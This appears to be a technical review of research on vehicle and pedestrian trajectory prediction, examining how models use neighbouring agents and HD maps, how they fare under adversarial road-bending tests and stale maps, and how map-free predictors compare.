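The evidence that models infer the road from other agents, even when they have an HD map, is a handful of pictures from the scenes whose forecasts changed most. In one, MultiPath++ predicts right turns in the middle of a straight road after the bystanders are removed. In another, Scene Transformer adds an implausibly wide right turn after the stationary cars on the cross street are removed. The second forecast's score on the usual metric improved, because one of its other paths now matched what the driver did.

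Pictures selected for their large changes can show that an effect occurs but not how often. The study's aggregate scores don't show this either, because minFDE, miss rate, mAP and the rate of overlaps with other agents don't measure whether a path leaves the road. Comparing the off-road rate before and after each deletion would have tested the idea directly.

The fourth deletion is an indirect test, because parked cars and standing queues should indicate where kerbs and lanes are, and a model that uses them to infer the road should do clearly worse without them. Error rose by 1.1 centimetres for MultiPath++ and 0.7 centimetres for Wayformer. It was almost unchanged for the version of Scene Transformer that predicts only the autonomous vehicle (0.250 metres before, 0.249 after), and it fell for two versions trained on all agents, in one case from 0.493 to 0.462 metres. Parked cars are therefore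 unlikely to be the main cause of the sensitivity, though models may still infer the road from them in particular scenes, or from moving traffic.

Overfitting has somewhat better support as an explanation. When the team kept training MultiPath++ far past the point where its validation error stopped falling, its forecasts became more sensitive to removing bystanders. In one example, the overtrained model predicted that the vehicle would slow down after bystanders were removed, even though the road was emptier. Training on more data reduced the sensitivity. When bystanders were removed, a version trained on a tenth of the Waymo data changed by 37 percent of its error, compared with 25 percent for the version trained on all of it.

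### Training with agents missing

If a model relies on accidental features of bystanders, one remedy is to remove some bystanders during training so that these features become unreliable. Nobody had labelled the bystanders in the training set, so Roelofs and colleagues used stationary agents as a rough substitute and randomly dropped them with a probability of 10 percent. They compared this with dropping agents whether or not they moved. In both cases they kept the agents that the benchmark asks models to predict. They used the version of MultiPath++ trained on all agents.

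| Training | minADE, full scenes | minADE, bystanders deleted | Average absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.900 m | 0.945 m | 0.226 m |
| Moving or stationary agents dropped | 0.948 m | 0.988 m | 0.209 m |
| Only stationary agents dropped | 0.819 m | 0.837 m | 0.183 m |

Dropping stationary agents during training reduced the average change per scene by 19 percent and the error on full scenes by 9 percent. The lower error on full scenes suggests that the model had been learning coincidental patterns from stationary agents, since familiarity with thinned-out scenes alone shouldn't improve predictions on full ones. Dropping moving agents as well made predictions more stable but less accurate, presumably because it sometimes removed the car that explained what the target agent did.

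The team also moved about 30,000 human-labelled scenes into the training data and dropped bystanders from them. The error on held-out scenes fell from 0.395 to 0.373 metres, but the change caused by removing bystanders, relative to that error, only fell from 38 to 37 percent. Neither method came close to removing the sensitivity to bystanders.

### A small benefit and a large reaction

Both studies found that average error rose little when neighbours were removed. The rise in minADE was at most a centimetre for Trajectron++ on the three standard benchmarks, and 1.9 centimetres for MultiPath++ when bystanders were removed. Only the MultiPath++ study also reports the absolute change in error, so the averages of Makansi and colleagues could come from a model that ignores its neighbours, or from one that reacts strongly to them, with reactions that hurt accuracy as often as they help.

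The social interaction score, which takes the maximum value over neighbours, was near zero, and this supports the first reading. If the model had responded to neighbours at random, at least one would have had a clearly positive value in most scenes, and the score would have been higher. Trajectron++ probably made very little use of neighbours on the standard benchmarks. MultiPath++ has a different fault, as its predictions on the Waymo data depend a good deal on neighbours, often for no good reason.

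Differences in the conditions also widen the gap between the results. The Waymo models get one second of history and forecast eight, and Waymo searched its recordings for interaction, so neighbours are more useful for prediction. In the retrained ablation by Ettinger and colleagues, adding neighbours to a model that already had the map cut vehicle error by 12 percent.

For a vehicle on the road, the absolute change matters more than the average, because a planner acts on one forecast at a time and an improvement in one scene doesn't make up for an error in another.

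### How much interaction the data contain

Makansi and colleagues attribute their result largely to the datasets, and recent work on finding interactive scenes supports them up to a point. Ding, Veer and colleagues (2025), in *Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios*, put the share of nuScenes scenarios with significant interaction below 10 percent. Their score measures how much the other agents' futures would change if the autonomous vehicle had behaved differently:

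$$S(\xi) = D\left(F(\xi),\, F(G(\xi))\right)$$

Here $\xi$ is the recorded scene, $G$ alters it, $F$ is a trained predictor that returns a distribution over future paths, and $D$ is the distance between two such distributions. The best version replaces the vehicle's recent history with short snippets of real driving, such as a turn or a lane change. It uses the Wasserstein distance for $D$, which is the least total distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. If a cyclist's forecast is the same whatever the vehicle did, the two aren't interacting.

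To check the score against human judgement, five annotators each picked the more interactive scene in 1,000 pairs. The team trained a model on these choices and used it to rank the validation set. The score's rank correlation with this ranking was above 0.82. Simple measures of crowding, such as the distance to the nearest agent or the number of agents within 5 metres, were poor guides to interaction, with correlations below 0.3.

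The figure of 10 percent depends on the threshold chosen for a continuous score, and it is not comparable with the 13 percent of Roelofs and colleagues, which is a share of agents. In a scene with 30 agents, 13 percent is about four, so nearly every busy scene could contain an influential agent while few scenes contain much interaction. When one car follows another on a straight road, the leader influences the follower constantly, but as long as both keep a steady speed, the follower's own history already reflects this, and a predictor loses nothing by ignoring the leader. Neighbours much more rarely reveal something that the target agent's history doesn't show yet.

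If rarity is the problem, training more on the rare scenes should help. Ding and colleagues ranked $N$ training scenes by how interactive they were and weighted each scene by $\exp(-r_i/(\tau N))$, where $r_i$ is its rank. With $\tau = 0.5$, the most interactive scene counts about seven times as much as the least interactive. Values of $\tau$ between 0.5 and 5 improved all four of their measures, including collision rate, but below 0.5 the planners overfitted to a few difficult scenes. The result fits the rarity explanation, but it concerns the vehicle's own plan and doesn't show that the networks used neighbours more.

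This score is an awkward tool for explaining why predictors ignore neighbours, because computing it takes a predictor. If that predictor ignored neighbours, the score would show no interaction in any scene. The study used a transformer trained from scratch on nuScenes, the same dataset on which Trajectron++ made no measurable use of neighbours. Yet the transformer's reactions to changes in one vehicle's history agreed well with what people regard as interaction. Some networks can evidently learn a good deal about interaction from nuScenes, even though it is scarce there. The transformer's reactions were also noisy, since Ding and colleagues attribute most of the scenes that the score wrongly flagged to an unstable predictor.

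### Pedestrians and basketball in 2026

Neighbours help most clearly in data where people are programmed to interact. *Three-Step Hierarchical Transformer for Multi-Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction* (2026) compares separately trained versions of one model on JTA, a dataset of pedestrians from a video game. With only the target agent's own track, the average error was 1.35 and the final error 2.94. Adding the other pedestrians' tracks reduced these to 1.02 and 2.03 (24 and 31 percent lower). Retraining Trajectron++ without neighbours made no difference on ETH-UCY, which records real pedestrians. Game characters avoid each other by programmed rules, which may be easier to learn than the habits of real people.

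*Social Graph Mamba* (2026) similarly reports that a component for social relations contributes most to the model's accuracy, in a simulated crowd whose groups the researchers had set up. Such results confirm that networks learn interaction when the data contain plenty of it, but they are weak evidence about real pavements.

Even in basketball, a few neighbours seem to be enough. *SRA* (2026) adds a module to three existing predictors that selects the most relevant neighbours for each player. Using five neighbours gave the best or nearly best results, and in most cases the results with three, five or ten were within 3 percent of each other. The exception is the LED predictor, whose final error rose from 1.161 with five neighbours to 2.303 with ten, while its average error rose only from 0.778 to 0.783. The jump in final error is therefore about as likely to be a misprint as a real failure.

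Shi (2026), in *Learn to Quantify Social Interaction with Constraints for Pedestrian Walking*, used real pedestrian data from ETH-UCY. The network assigns each neighbour one of three interaction types without using labels. One type occurs mostly when two people approach each other at close range, and another when they walk side by side. The third occurs equally in all situations, and Shi interprets it as little or no interaction. Using the types lowered the average final error of a single forecast from 1.22 to 0.78 metres.

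The comparison model also uses neighbours but combines them through attention, so the 0.44-metre difference measures the value of sorting neighbours, not of having them. In the test by Schöller and colleagues, constant velocity, which ignores neighbours, had a final error of 0.83 metres on the same data. The sorted version was 5 centimetres better than that, and the attention version was much worse. The comparison is rough because Shi's network draws its single forecast at random from a distribution, which adds error. Still, a large benefit from neighbours seems unlikely in these scenes.

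### Newer driving models

Mészáros and colleagues tested a version of their joint predictor with an empty interaction graph. The network also uses this graph to encode past motion, so no neighbour's history should reach the target agent, which makes this version close to a model retrained without neighbours. They compared it with a version that learned its edges from data and several that used fixed rules, one of which connects two agents if their paths would have crossed at normal speed. The table gives the final error for whole scenes in metres, for the best of six samples, averaged over five training runs. The last three rows are roundabouts from the rounD dataset.

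| Dataset | No edges | Edges learned from data | Edges from the crossing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse | 5.53 | 10.65 | 5.44 |
| INTERACTION | 2.00 | 2.23 | 2.06 |
| nuScenes | 10.19 | 12.15 | 9.74 |
| rounD, location 0 | 14.89 | 16.36 | 13.44 |
| rounD, location 1 | 9.52 | 11.49 | 9.29 |
| rounD, location 2 | 8.91 | 9.19 | 9.59 |

The learned edges did worse than no edges on every dataset. On Argoverse, results varied widely across the five runs, so some must have failed outright. The crossing rule cut the error by 4 percent on nuScenes and by 10 percent at the first roundabout, where the network had only 971 training examples. At the third roundabout, with nearly 12,000 examples, the version without edges was better.

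These roundabout scenes all show a driver waiting for a gap in traffic, where neighbours ought to matter more than almost anywhere. Best-of-six scoring could hide their contribution, since one sample can enter and another can wait. The likelihood that the models gave to the true paths does not have this problem, and it was best without edges at two of the three roundabouts. A recent network, it seems, can fail to benefit from neighbours even where drivers plainly depend on them.

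*Recall to Predict* provides the most striking evidence on the other side. Its model picks six paths from a bank of 4,096 recorded ones and then refines them. While picking, it can attend to the target agent's history, to neighbours, or to an empty option. The empty option lets the model give little weight to every input, which an ordinary softmax over the inputs would not allow. About 50 percent of the weight went to the empty option, 42 percent to neighbours and less than 8 percent to the target agent's own history, with nearly all of that last share on the final four time steps.

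Taken at face value, this reverses the finding of Makansi and colleagues. But the model also uses the target agent's history later, when it refines its paths using a vector that already combines that history with the rest of the scene. The accuracy figures are also much less dramatic than the weights. Switching off the gate for neighbours raised minFDE only from 1.248 to 1.255 metres, while mAP fell from 0.308 to 0.292. Neighbours made almost no difference to where the best path ended and a modest difference to how well the model scored its paths. This is what one would expect if winner-take-all training lets a model cover both "go" and "wait", so that it needs the neighbours only to judge which is more likely.

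In each of the six picks, the model also tends to concentrate on a different neighbour. The model does not use the map at this stage, so the tracks of other cars are its main clue to where the roads lead. A car that has just turned left may lead the model to pick a left-turning path even if that car has no effect on the target agent.

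## Whether predictors follow a road that is unfamiliar or wrongly mapped

A predictor can make bad forecasts even when it has a map, in two cases. In the first, the map is correct but the road has a shape that was rare or absent in the training data, such as a sharp double bend for a model trained mostly on straight city streets. In the second, the road has changed and the stored map still shows the old lanes. A predictor should rely on the map less in the second case than in the first, so training that helps with one may hurt with the other. Researchers have tested unfamiliar roads far more thoroughly than outdated maps.

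### Bending the road ahead

The best-known test of unfamiliar roads is *scene attack*, from *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*. It takes a recorded Argoverse 1 scene and bends the road ahead of the target agent, leaving the road behind it unchanged. With the car at the origin and facing along the x-axis, each map point $(x, y)$ moves to

$$(x,\; y + f(x - b))$$

where $b$ is 5 metres and $f$ is zero for negative values, so the first 5 metres ahead stay as they were. There are three kinds of bend:

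- A *smooth turn* curves for a set distance and then runs straight at the angle it has reached. In the paper's illustration, $f(x) = 0.002x^3$ for 10 metres. By then the road has moved 2 metres sideways, and it continues at an angle of about 31 degrees.
- A *double turn* subtracts a second copy of the same turn a little further on. With the second turn starting 10 metres after the first, the road ends up parallel to its old course but 6 metres to the side.
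- A *ripple* swings the road from side to side in a cosine wave. The illustrated one is 12 metres wide, with a full wave about every 59 metres.

The attack also moves the other agents, so the tracks of any cars on the bent stretch follow the new road. The lanes and any traffic ahead show the bend, but the target agent's own history does not.

The attack caps the car's speed at $\sqrt{\mu g R}$, where $R$ is the tightest radius on the new road, $g$ is gravity and $\mu$ is a friction coefficient of 0.7. The cap is needed because missing a bend too sharp to drive at the car's speed would be weak evidence against a predictor. The illustrated smooth turn has a tightest radius of about 13 metres, so its cap is 9.4 metres per second. If the recorded car was travelling at 14 metres per second, the attack slows its history to 9.4.

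The software then tries 60 bends on each scene and keeps the one that puts the most of the tested model's predicted points off the road. The table gives the percentage of scenes in which at least one predicted point left the road. For the last column, the search could use all three kinds of bend.

| Model | Original scenes | Smooth turn | Double turn | Ripple | Worst of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
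| DATF | 2 | 77 | 76 | 80 | 82 |
| WIMP | 1 | 46 | 50 | 58 | 63 |
| LaneGCN | 1 | 40 | 60 | 62 | 66 |
| Rule-based lane follower | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

DATF is a generative model whose training already discourages off-road paths. WIMP, from *What-If Motion Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2020), uses attention over lanes and a graph of neighbours. Neither model assigns probabilities to its paths, so the test scores whichever path is closest to the true one, which should favour them. LaneGCN is scored on its most probable path. In the scenes where LaneGCN failed, about a third of that path lay off the road.

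The lane follower steers along the centre of the lane within a car's physical limits. It scored zero for leaving the road, so the bent roads were drivable and the map contained everything needed to stay on them.

### How to read the 66 percent

The 66 percent is a worst-case figure and doesn't estimate how often LaneGCN's predictions would leave a real road. If each bend had only a 2 percent chance of making the model fail, independently of the others, trying sixty bends per scene would produce at least one failure in $1 - 0.98^{60}$, or about 70 percent, of scenes.

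Single bends seem much more harmful than that, though. In *Stay on Track*, Hallgarten, Kisa and colleagues (2023) applied each kind of bend once to the left and once to the right and reported the worse result. On double turns, LaneGCN gave 64 percent of its probability to paths that left the road, compared with 0.7 percent on the original scenes. The bends also transfer between models, as those the search had found against WIMP sent LaneGCN off the road in 63 percent of cases.

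Sharper bends caused more failures. The original search made LaneGCN leave the road in 8 percent of scenes at a ninth of the full strength and in 35 percent at a third. Left bends caused more failures than right ones, possibly because of an imbalance in the training data.

The speed cap also makes the scenes less natural than they look, because it is set at the point where the tyres lose grip, and few people drive at that limit. A driver who kept sideways acceleration to 0.3 g would brake before the 13-metre bend and take it at about 6 metres per second. In the attacked scene, the car's history shows no sign of a driver preparing for a bend, so the model lacks a clue that real traffic would usually provide.

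### Why the models go straight on

In the scene attack test, models received a correct map of the new road but mostly kept predicting paths that had suited the old one. Hallgarten and colleagues note that the forecasts hardly changed. Predictors that simply trusted their maps would have done well, so this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the map dominates their predictions.

Hallgarten and colleagues suspect that the models extrapolate the target agent's past motion. To test this, they retrained LaneGCN with that motion hidden at random or removed entirely. They also ran a baseline that ignores the map and continues at one of several fixed accelerations. The table shows the percentage of probability on paths that leave the road.

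| Version | Original scenes | Smooth turn | Double turn | Ripple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneGCN | 0.7 | 38.2 | 63.9 | 61.2 |
| History hidden at random in training | 0.7 | 45.7 | 59.6 | 57.2 |
| No history at all | 1.0 | 54.7 | 68.6 | 67.8 |
| Constant acceleration, no map | 14.5 | 58.2 | 57.6 | 61.9 |
| LaneGCN in lane coordinates | 1.1 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 2.9 |

On double turns and ripples, LaneGCN with a correct map did no better than a forecast with no map. Removing the car's motion history made the predictions slightly worse, so extrapolation from past motion can't be the whole explanation. A model without history still has the car's heading as input. Most recorded cars go roughly straight on, so predicting a spread of fairly straight paths does well in training whether or not the model is given past motion.

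Traffic simulation offers some similar evidence. *Path Diffuser* (Lee, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) presents a generator that places agents on a map and draws their paths. On bent roads, the version without lane-based guidance often drew straight paths that ignored the bend. It couldn't have been copying the agents' past motion, because the generator isn't given any. Lee and colleagues attribute the errors to the compact code in which the model stores paths, which they say can't express enough shapes.

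These results are consistent with the finding that retraining LaneGCN without the map makes it worse on ordinary scenes. The network has evidently learned to use lanes in the arrangements common in Pittsburgh and Miami, perhaps to decide between going straight and turning at a junction, but it hasn't learned the general rule that a path should follow its lane wherever the lane goes.

### Teaching models to follow the bend

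The simplest remedy is to train on bent roads. After only ten further passes over a mixture of original and attacked scenes, LaneGCN's off-road rate under the full search fell from 66 to 46 percent, and its errors on the original scenes didn't change. But 46 percent is still high for a model trained on the same three kinds of bend, and the result doesn't show how the model would do on a roundabout or a hairpin.

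Another approach is to penalise off-road paths directly. *A Multi-Loss Strategy for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* adds this term to the training loss:

$$L_{\text{off}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max\left(\phi(y^i_t) + m,\; 0\right)$$

Here $\phi$ is the distance from the predicted point $y^i_t$ to the edge of the drivable area, negative inside the area, and $m$ is a safety margin. The sum covers all $M$ predicted paths, so it also corrects paths that winner-take-all training ignores. The paper uses the same quantity to measure off-road driving, averaging it over bends of different kinds and strengths instead of taking the worst bend.

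On Argoverse 2, bending the roads raised this measure for Wayformer from 0.68 to 4.16 without the penalty and from 0.28 to 1.69 with it, a sixfold increase in both cases. On nuScenes, it rose from 2.73 to 8.89 without the penalty and from 1.58 to 7.41 with it. The penalised model leaves the road less often on both datasets, with or without bends, but bends still multiply its off-road driving by at least as much as they do without the penalty. The paper's headline figure, a 37 percent reduction on attacked scenes, matches its results only if one picks the better of two versions for each model and dataset. The version with all three of the paper's penalties averages a 26 percent reduction.

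Hallgarten and colleagues got much larger gains by changing the coordinates. They describe each position by its distance along a lane and its distance to the side, a system called a *Frenet frame*. Every lane is a straight line in these coordinates, so a model that tends to predict straight paths will follow a bend without having learned to. Their wrapper finds the lane the car is in, extends it 110 metres ahead, and makes a copy for every branch at a fork. It runs the unchanged predictor once per copy, converts the predicted paths back to the original coordinates, and keeps the six most probable, leaving out near-duplicates. LaneGCN's off-road probability on double turns dropped from 63.9 to 3.5 percent.

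The wrapper reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary roads, raising LaneGCN's minFDE from 1.08 to 1.23 metres. Choosing the wrong lane accounts for over a third of that increase, since minFDE was 1.17 metres when the researchers supplied the right lane. Predicted paths can also stay on the road and still be inaccurate. On double turns, the most probable path ended more than 2 metres from the target in 70 percent of cases, although the target is only the recorded path bent to fit the new road.

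Path Diffuser uses lane coordinates more loosely, to generate candidate paths that guide the final ones. On bent roads its cars finished on average 1.52 metres from the lane centre, compared with 1.90 without the candidates and 1.16 for the recorded traffic. Part of the gain comes directly from the method, which steers each path towards the nearest candidate at every step of generation. The experiment also shows that off-road rates can be misleading, since the baseline with the lowest rate on bent roads did well largely because many of its cars barely moved.

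### New layouts and new datasets

In *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) used real scenes rather than artificial bends, and split them so that the test roads differed from the training roads. They turned the map of each of about 45,000 Waymo scenes into a graph, summarised each graph's structure numerically, and grouped similar graphs into ten clusters. They then held out the most clearly separated clusters for testing. The table gives minFDE in metres for six predicted paths.

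| Model | Layouts like those in training | Held-out layouts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own track only | 8.04 | 7.68 | −5% |
| AutoBot | 2.53 | 3.46 | +37% |
| Scene Transformer | 3.88 | 4.56 | +17% |
| Wayformer | 2.72 | 2.93 | +8% |
| MTR | 3.24 | 3.49 | +8% |

The held-out roads were simpler than the rest, mostly long straight corridors with few crossings. The model that saw only the target agent's own track did slightly better on them. All four models with a map and neighbours did worse, so something they had learned about busier layouts didn't carry over. The benchmark doesn't show whether the lanes or the traffic caused this, because the track-only model lacks both. With a random split, the gap between the two sets was never much more than 1 percent, but each model was trained only once, so the 8 percent results are somewhat uncertain.

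The scores don't include an off-road rate, so every forecast may have stayed on the road and only got the speed wrong. Navarro and colleagues lean towards this explanation, because predicting motion along long corridors mainly requires judging braking and acceleration well. The models that did worse on the held-out roads still beat the simple model by a wide margin. Wayformer's error there was well under half the simple model's.

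The same benchmark has a split that holds out the scenes with the most bystanders and removes those bystanders for the test. The average minFDE rose by 21 percent on this split, compared with 13 percent for unfamiliar layouts. But the error of the own-track model, which never takes bystanders as input, also rose, by 12 percent, so part of the 21 percent increase comes from harder scenes.

Testing on a different dataset is harder. In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving via Polynomial Representations*, Yao, Yan and colleagues (2024) trained models on Argoverse 2 and tested them on Waymo. To make the tasks match, they gave every model five seconds of history, scored only the first 4.1 seconds of the forecast, and dropped map features that one dataset lacked. For a single forecast, the final error of QCNet, the query-based model from *Query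 Centric Trajectory Prediction*, rose by 46 percent. The increase was 72 percent when QCNet was trained on only the one designated agent per scene instead of all agents, so training on more kinds of agents evidently helped.

The ranking of the models also changed between datasets, so a model's rank on one dataset is weak evidence of its rank on another. Forecast-MAE was about as good as QCNet on Argoverse 2 but much worse on Waymo. The team's own small model, which describes tracks and lanes as polynomials, was behind both on Argoverse 2 but ahead of them on several measures on Waymo. Mirroring scenes left to right, a standard way to create more training data, lowered the polynomial model's final error on Argoverse 2 from 2.56 to 2.50 metres but raised it on Waymo from 3.45 to 3.53.

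These increases can't be attributed to road shape alone, because the two datasets also differ in their sensors, in how software cleaned up the tracks, and in how the organisers chose scenes and drew the map. For example, Waymo's lane segments are longer than Argoverse 2's, so a network can receive different input for the same street.

There is even less evidence on new cities. Navarro and colleagues leave transfer between places to future work. The scene-attack study looked for real roads that resemble its artificial ones. It took 20,000 map squares from each of New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico and used LaneGCN's own map encoder to find the closest matches. LaneGCN's predictions left the road in examples from all four places. The study shows that such roads exist but gives no failure rate. Its maps came from OpenStreetMap, whose coarser format may have contributed to the failures.

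### When the map is wrong

All the tests so far gave the model a correct map. In *Trust, but Verify*, Lambert and Hays (2021) studied how often maps are correct on real streets, using 1,043 recordings from a fleet of test vehicles in six North American cities. In over 200 of the recordings, the onboard map no longer matched the road. They call such a map *stale* and the task of noticing it *map change detection*.

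They divided each city into squares of 30 by 30 metres and counted permanent changes to lanes and crossings over five months. In Pittsburgh, 7 squares in 1,000 changed, in Miami 4, and in Palo Alto fewer than 1. A vehicle would meet a changed square about once in every 18,000 squares it entered, or roughly once every 540 kilometres. A fleet would therefore meet changed squares routinely, though a single driver rarely would. The count leaves out highways, as well as temporary changes such as roadworks, which are far more common than permanent changes in cities.

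Much less is known about how a stale map affects a forecast. Gogoi and colleagues point out that most predictors treat the agents as uncertain and the map as fixed. *Planning-inspired Hierarchical Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2023) reports one of the few direct tests of a faulty map. The researchers deleted up to 10 percent of the map locations around the target agent's true future path, without retraining any model. The errors of their own model, PiH, rose by 20 to 30 percent, while those of DenseTNT and PRIME, two other models that build their forecasts from the map, grew several times over.

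The PiH paper attributes the model's stability to some of its candidate paths, which come from common patterns of motion and don't depend on lanes. PRIME generates its paths in lane coordinates. This protects a model on an unfamiliar bend, but it may also make the model fail when part of its lane is missing from the map. That is only one comparison, though, and as in other tests that remove input from a trained model, unfamiliar input may explain part of the drop in performance. A gap is also a milder fault than a wrong lane because it doesn't indicate a false direction.

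Some maps are incomplete from the start. *Streaming Real-Time Trajectory Prediction Using Endpoint-Aware Modeling* (Prutsch, Schinagl and Possegger, 2026) presents a predictor that scores among the best on Argoverse 2 and shows six scenes in which it failed. In one, a car begins to turn into a driveway missing from the lane data. The paper reports that inadequate maps, particularly those with missing driveways, often contribute to failures, but it gives no count. In the other five scenes, cars stop or wait with no visible reason or no clear next move, and a better map wouldn't have prevented the failures.

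A correct map can also have the same effect as a wrong one if the vehicle misjudges its own position. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists this sensitivity among the drawbacks of HD maps. A one-degree error in the vehicle's estimated heading makes lanes 50 metres ahead appear almost 0.9 metres out of place.

Most work on changed roads is about detecting the changes and updating the map. Examples of real changes are hard to collect, so Lambert and Hays trained their detectors on correct maps altered by computer. The detectors recognised real changes, but clearly less well than artificial ones. *M3TR* (2024) describes the same gap in later research that trains on heavily modified maps. *High Definition Map Mapping and Update* (2024) calls change detection a relatively new field and notes that some methods detect only changed lane markings.

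Newer systems build the check into the mapping software. *RTMap* (2025) compares the vehicle's sensor data with a stored map and keeps that map up to date. *Uni-PrevPredMap* (2025) trains with no stored map, with its own earlier output, and with faulty stored maps, so that it doesn't come to depend on any one of these conditions. *SceneEdited* (2025) adds a city-scale benchmark for updating the 3D point clouds beneath HD maps. These projects measure the quality of the map, but none shows how much a map error degrades forecasts before it is corrected.

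Researchers could test whether a predictor follows a wrong map by reversing scene attack. They would keep the recorded tracks, alter the map by shifting a lane or deleting a turn, and check whether the forecast follows the tracks or the altered map. Lambert and Hays found such edits easy to make because an HD map is a list of lines and shapes. Researchers should run both tests on the same models, since a model that does well on scene attack by keeping to its mapped lane could do badly on the reverse.

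Forecasts might help find map errors. *What-If Motion Prediction for Autonomous Driving* suggests looking for places where accurate forecasts repeatedly disagree with the mapped lanes, then giving those lanes less weight. It shows three intersections where the mapped lanes did not match what most drivers did. The method depends on forecasts that stay accurate where the map is wrong, because a predictor that follows an outdated lane would agree with the map and leave the error undetected.

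## Whether other road users or live sensing can replace a stored map

A predictor needs a stored map less if it can get the same information elsewhere. Researchers have tried inferring the road layout from the movement of traffic, learning from a map during training and then predicting without one, and using lanes that the vehicle's software detects from its cameras.

### Predicting where the neighbours are going

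To make up for the missing lane connections, Xiong and colleagues predict where each agent is heading. Their network encodes each agent's two-second history and runs two rounds of attention between agents. From the result it predicts one *goal* per agent, meaning its position three seconds ahead. Up to this point, the network describes each pair of agents by their present positions and headings. For the third and last round, it describes them by their goals instead:

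$$e_{ij} = \phi\left(R_i^\top(\hat{s}_j - \hat{s}_i),\; \cos\Delta_{ij},\; \sin\Delta_{ij}\right)$$

Here $\hat{s}_i$ and $\hat{s}_j$ are the goals of the target agent and the neighbour, $R_i^\top$ rotates the difference into the target agent's frame, $\Delta_{ij}$ is the angle between the directions of the two goals, and $\phi$ is a small network.

Suppose the target agent drives along the x-axis at 10 metres per second, with a goal at (30, 0), and a neighbour drives level with it, 3.5 metres to its left. If the neighbour is about to merge, its goal might be (20, 0), 10 metres directly behind the target agent's goal. If its lane is about to branch off, its goal might be (25, 15), 5 metres behind and 15 metres to the left. The last round of attention receives very different numbers in these two cases, even though the agents' present positions are identical.

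The network computes the goals from the same tracks, so they add no new evidence and help only if the tracks already indicate what each driver will do. Each agent also gets only one goal. If a car is equally likely to continue to (30, 0) or turn left to (12, 15), training pushes that goal to a point between them, such as (21, 7.5), which lies on neither route. Xiong and colleagues list goals that differ between the predicted paths as future work.

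On the Argoverse 1 validation set, removing both the goals and the goal-based pair descriptions raised minFDE by 3 percent, from 1.128 to 1.163 metres. The network has two banks of five parallel sub-networks, one that processes messages between agents and one that then updates each agent. Enlarging both banks to six sub-networks raised minFDE by 1.8 centimetres, about half as much as removing the goal information did. The benefit of the goal information is therefore not much larger than the effect of adjusting the network's size.

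### Comparing map-free and map-based models

When the goal-pair model predicts six paths, it has a minADE of 0.72 metres, a minFDE of 1.13 metres and a miss rate of 12 percent. Xiong and colleagues find that it beats several older map-based models, but their comparison leaves out some strong competitors. *Map-Free Trajectory Prediction with Map Distillation and Hierarchical Encoding*, which presents a model called MFTP, gives those competitors' scores on the same validation set.

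| Model | Map at prediction time | minADE | minFDE | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-pair model | none | 0.72 m | 1.13 m | 12% |
| HiVT, larger version | none | 0.73 m | 1.15 m | 13% |
| MFTP, ordinary training | none | 0.70 m | 1.10 m | 12% |
| MFTP, distillation | none | 0.68 m | 1.07 m | 11% |
| LaneGCN | HD map | 0.71 m | 1.08 m | – |
| DSP | HD map | 0.72 m | 0.99 m | 9% |
| HiVT, larger version | HD map | 0.66 m | 0.97 m | 9% |
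| MFTP, full network | HD map | 0.65 m | 1.01 m | 9% |

The best map-free model now matches LaneGCN, a map-based model from 2020, but newer map-based models have improved as well. A fairer comparison is between the same network with and without a map. The map reduces final error by 18 centimetres in HiVT and by 9 centimetres in MFTP, or 6 after distillation.

The goal-pair model's lead over earlier map-free models is also smaller than it looks. Xiong and colleagues report that it beats map-free HiVT by 12 centimetres, but they compare it with the smaller HiVT, which represents each agent with 64 numbers. Their own network uses 128, and its lead over the HiVT of that size is about 2 centimetres. One of their wins over a map-based model is also doubtful, because their table lists the same two errors for TPCN, 0.82 and 1.32 metres, with and without its map, which suggests a copying mistake.

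Map-free models compare better with map-based ones on the validation scenes than on the harder Argoverse 1 test set. A map reduces HiVT's final error by 18 centimetres on the validation set and 31 on the test set, and the distilled MFTP's by 6 and 16. Xiong and colleagues give no test-set results for their goal-pair model. The final errors of map-free HiVT and MFTP were about 30 percent higher on the test set than on the validation set, and a similar rise would take the goal-pair model's final error to about 1.5 metres, compared with 1.22 for MFTP with a map.

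The MFTP paper also reports *Brier-minFDE*, which adds $(1-p)^2$ to the final error, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to its best path. On the test set, this penalty averages 0.67 for HiVT both with and without the map. For MFTP, it is 0.63 with the map and 0.67 without it. A model that gave all six paths equal probability would have a penalty of 0.69. The map therefore improves the paths but does little to help these models judge which one the driver will take.

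### Longer horizons, junctions and empty roads

All of these errors are for three-second forecasts. A car 40 metres from a junction and travelling at 10 metres per second reaches it after four seconds, so a three-second forecast ends before the turn. An eight-second forecast includes the turn and 40 metres of road beyond it. In the Waymo ablation, which used an eight-second horizon, removing the map but keeping the neighbouring agents raised the average error by 23 percent. Neither of the two map-free designs has published results at that range, so their small gap on Argoverse 1 is weak evidence about longer forecasts.

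At junctions, a map-free model does best when the driver has already begun the manoeuvre. Xiong and colleagues tested their Argoverse-trained model on recordings from campus roads without retraining it, and they show two selected cases. The best predicted path ended 0.22 metres from the true endpoint on a bend and 0.48 metres away on a nearly straight road, but on the bend the car's past track already curved in the right direction. Xiong and colleagues expect more off-road predictions at large unmarked roundabouts and at ramps where the tracks are uninformative.

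*GContextFormer* handles ramps by giving its network a fixed set of typical paths. The method rotates all recorded future paths to a common orientation, groups them by shape, and averages each group into a template. The templates partly replace lane information, since they show what a turn usually looks like, but they don't show whether a given road has one. The tests cover eight highway-ramp sites from a single dataset, so it isn't clear how well the templates would fit a tighter curve elsewhere.

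Nearby agents matter most when there is no map. In MFTP, retraining without attention between agents raised minFDE from 1.30 to 1.62 metres, or 25 percent, while removing attention over each agent's own past raised it by only 5 percent. These versions were trained on a fifth of the training data. The paper attributes the result to tracks reflecting the shape of the road, which fits the overlap in the Waymo data. Some of the 25 percent probably comes from real interaction, though, because the test can't separate the effect of a car that reveals a lane from that of a car that makes the target agent brake.

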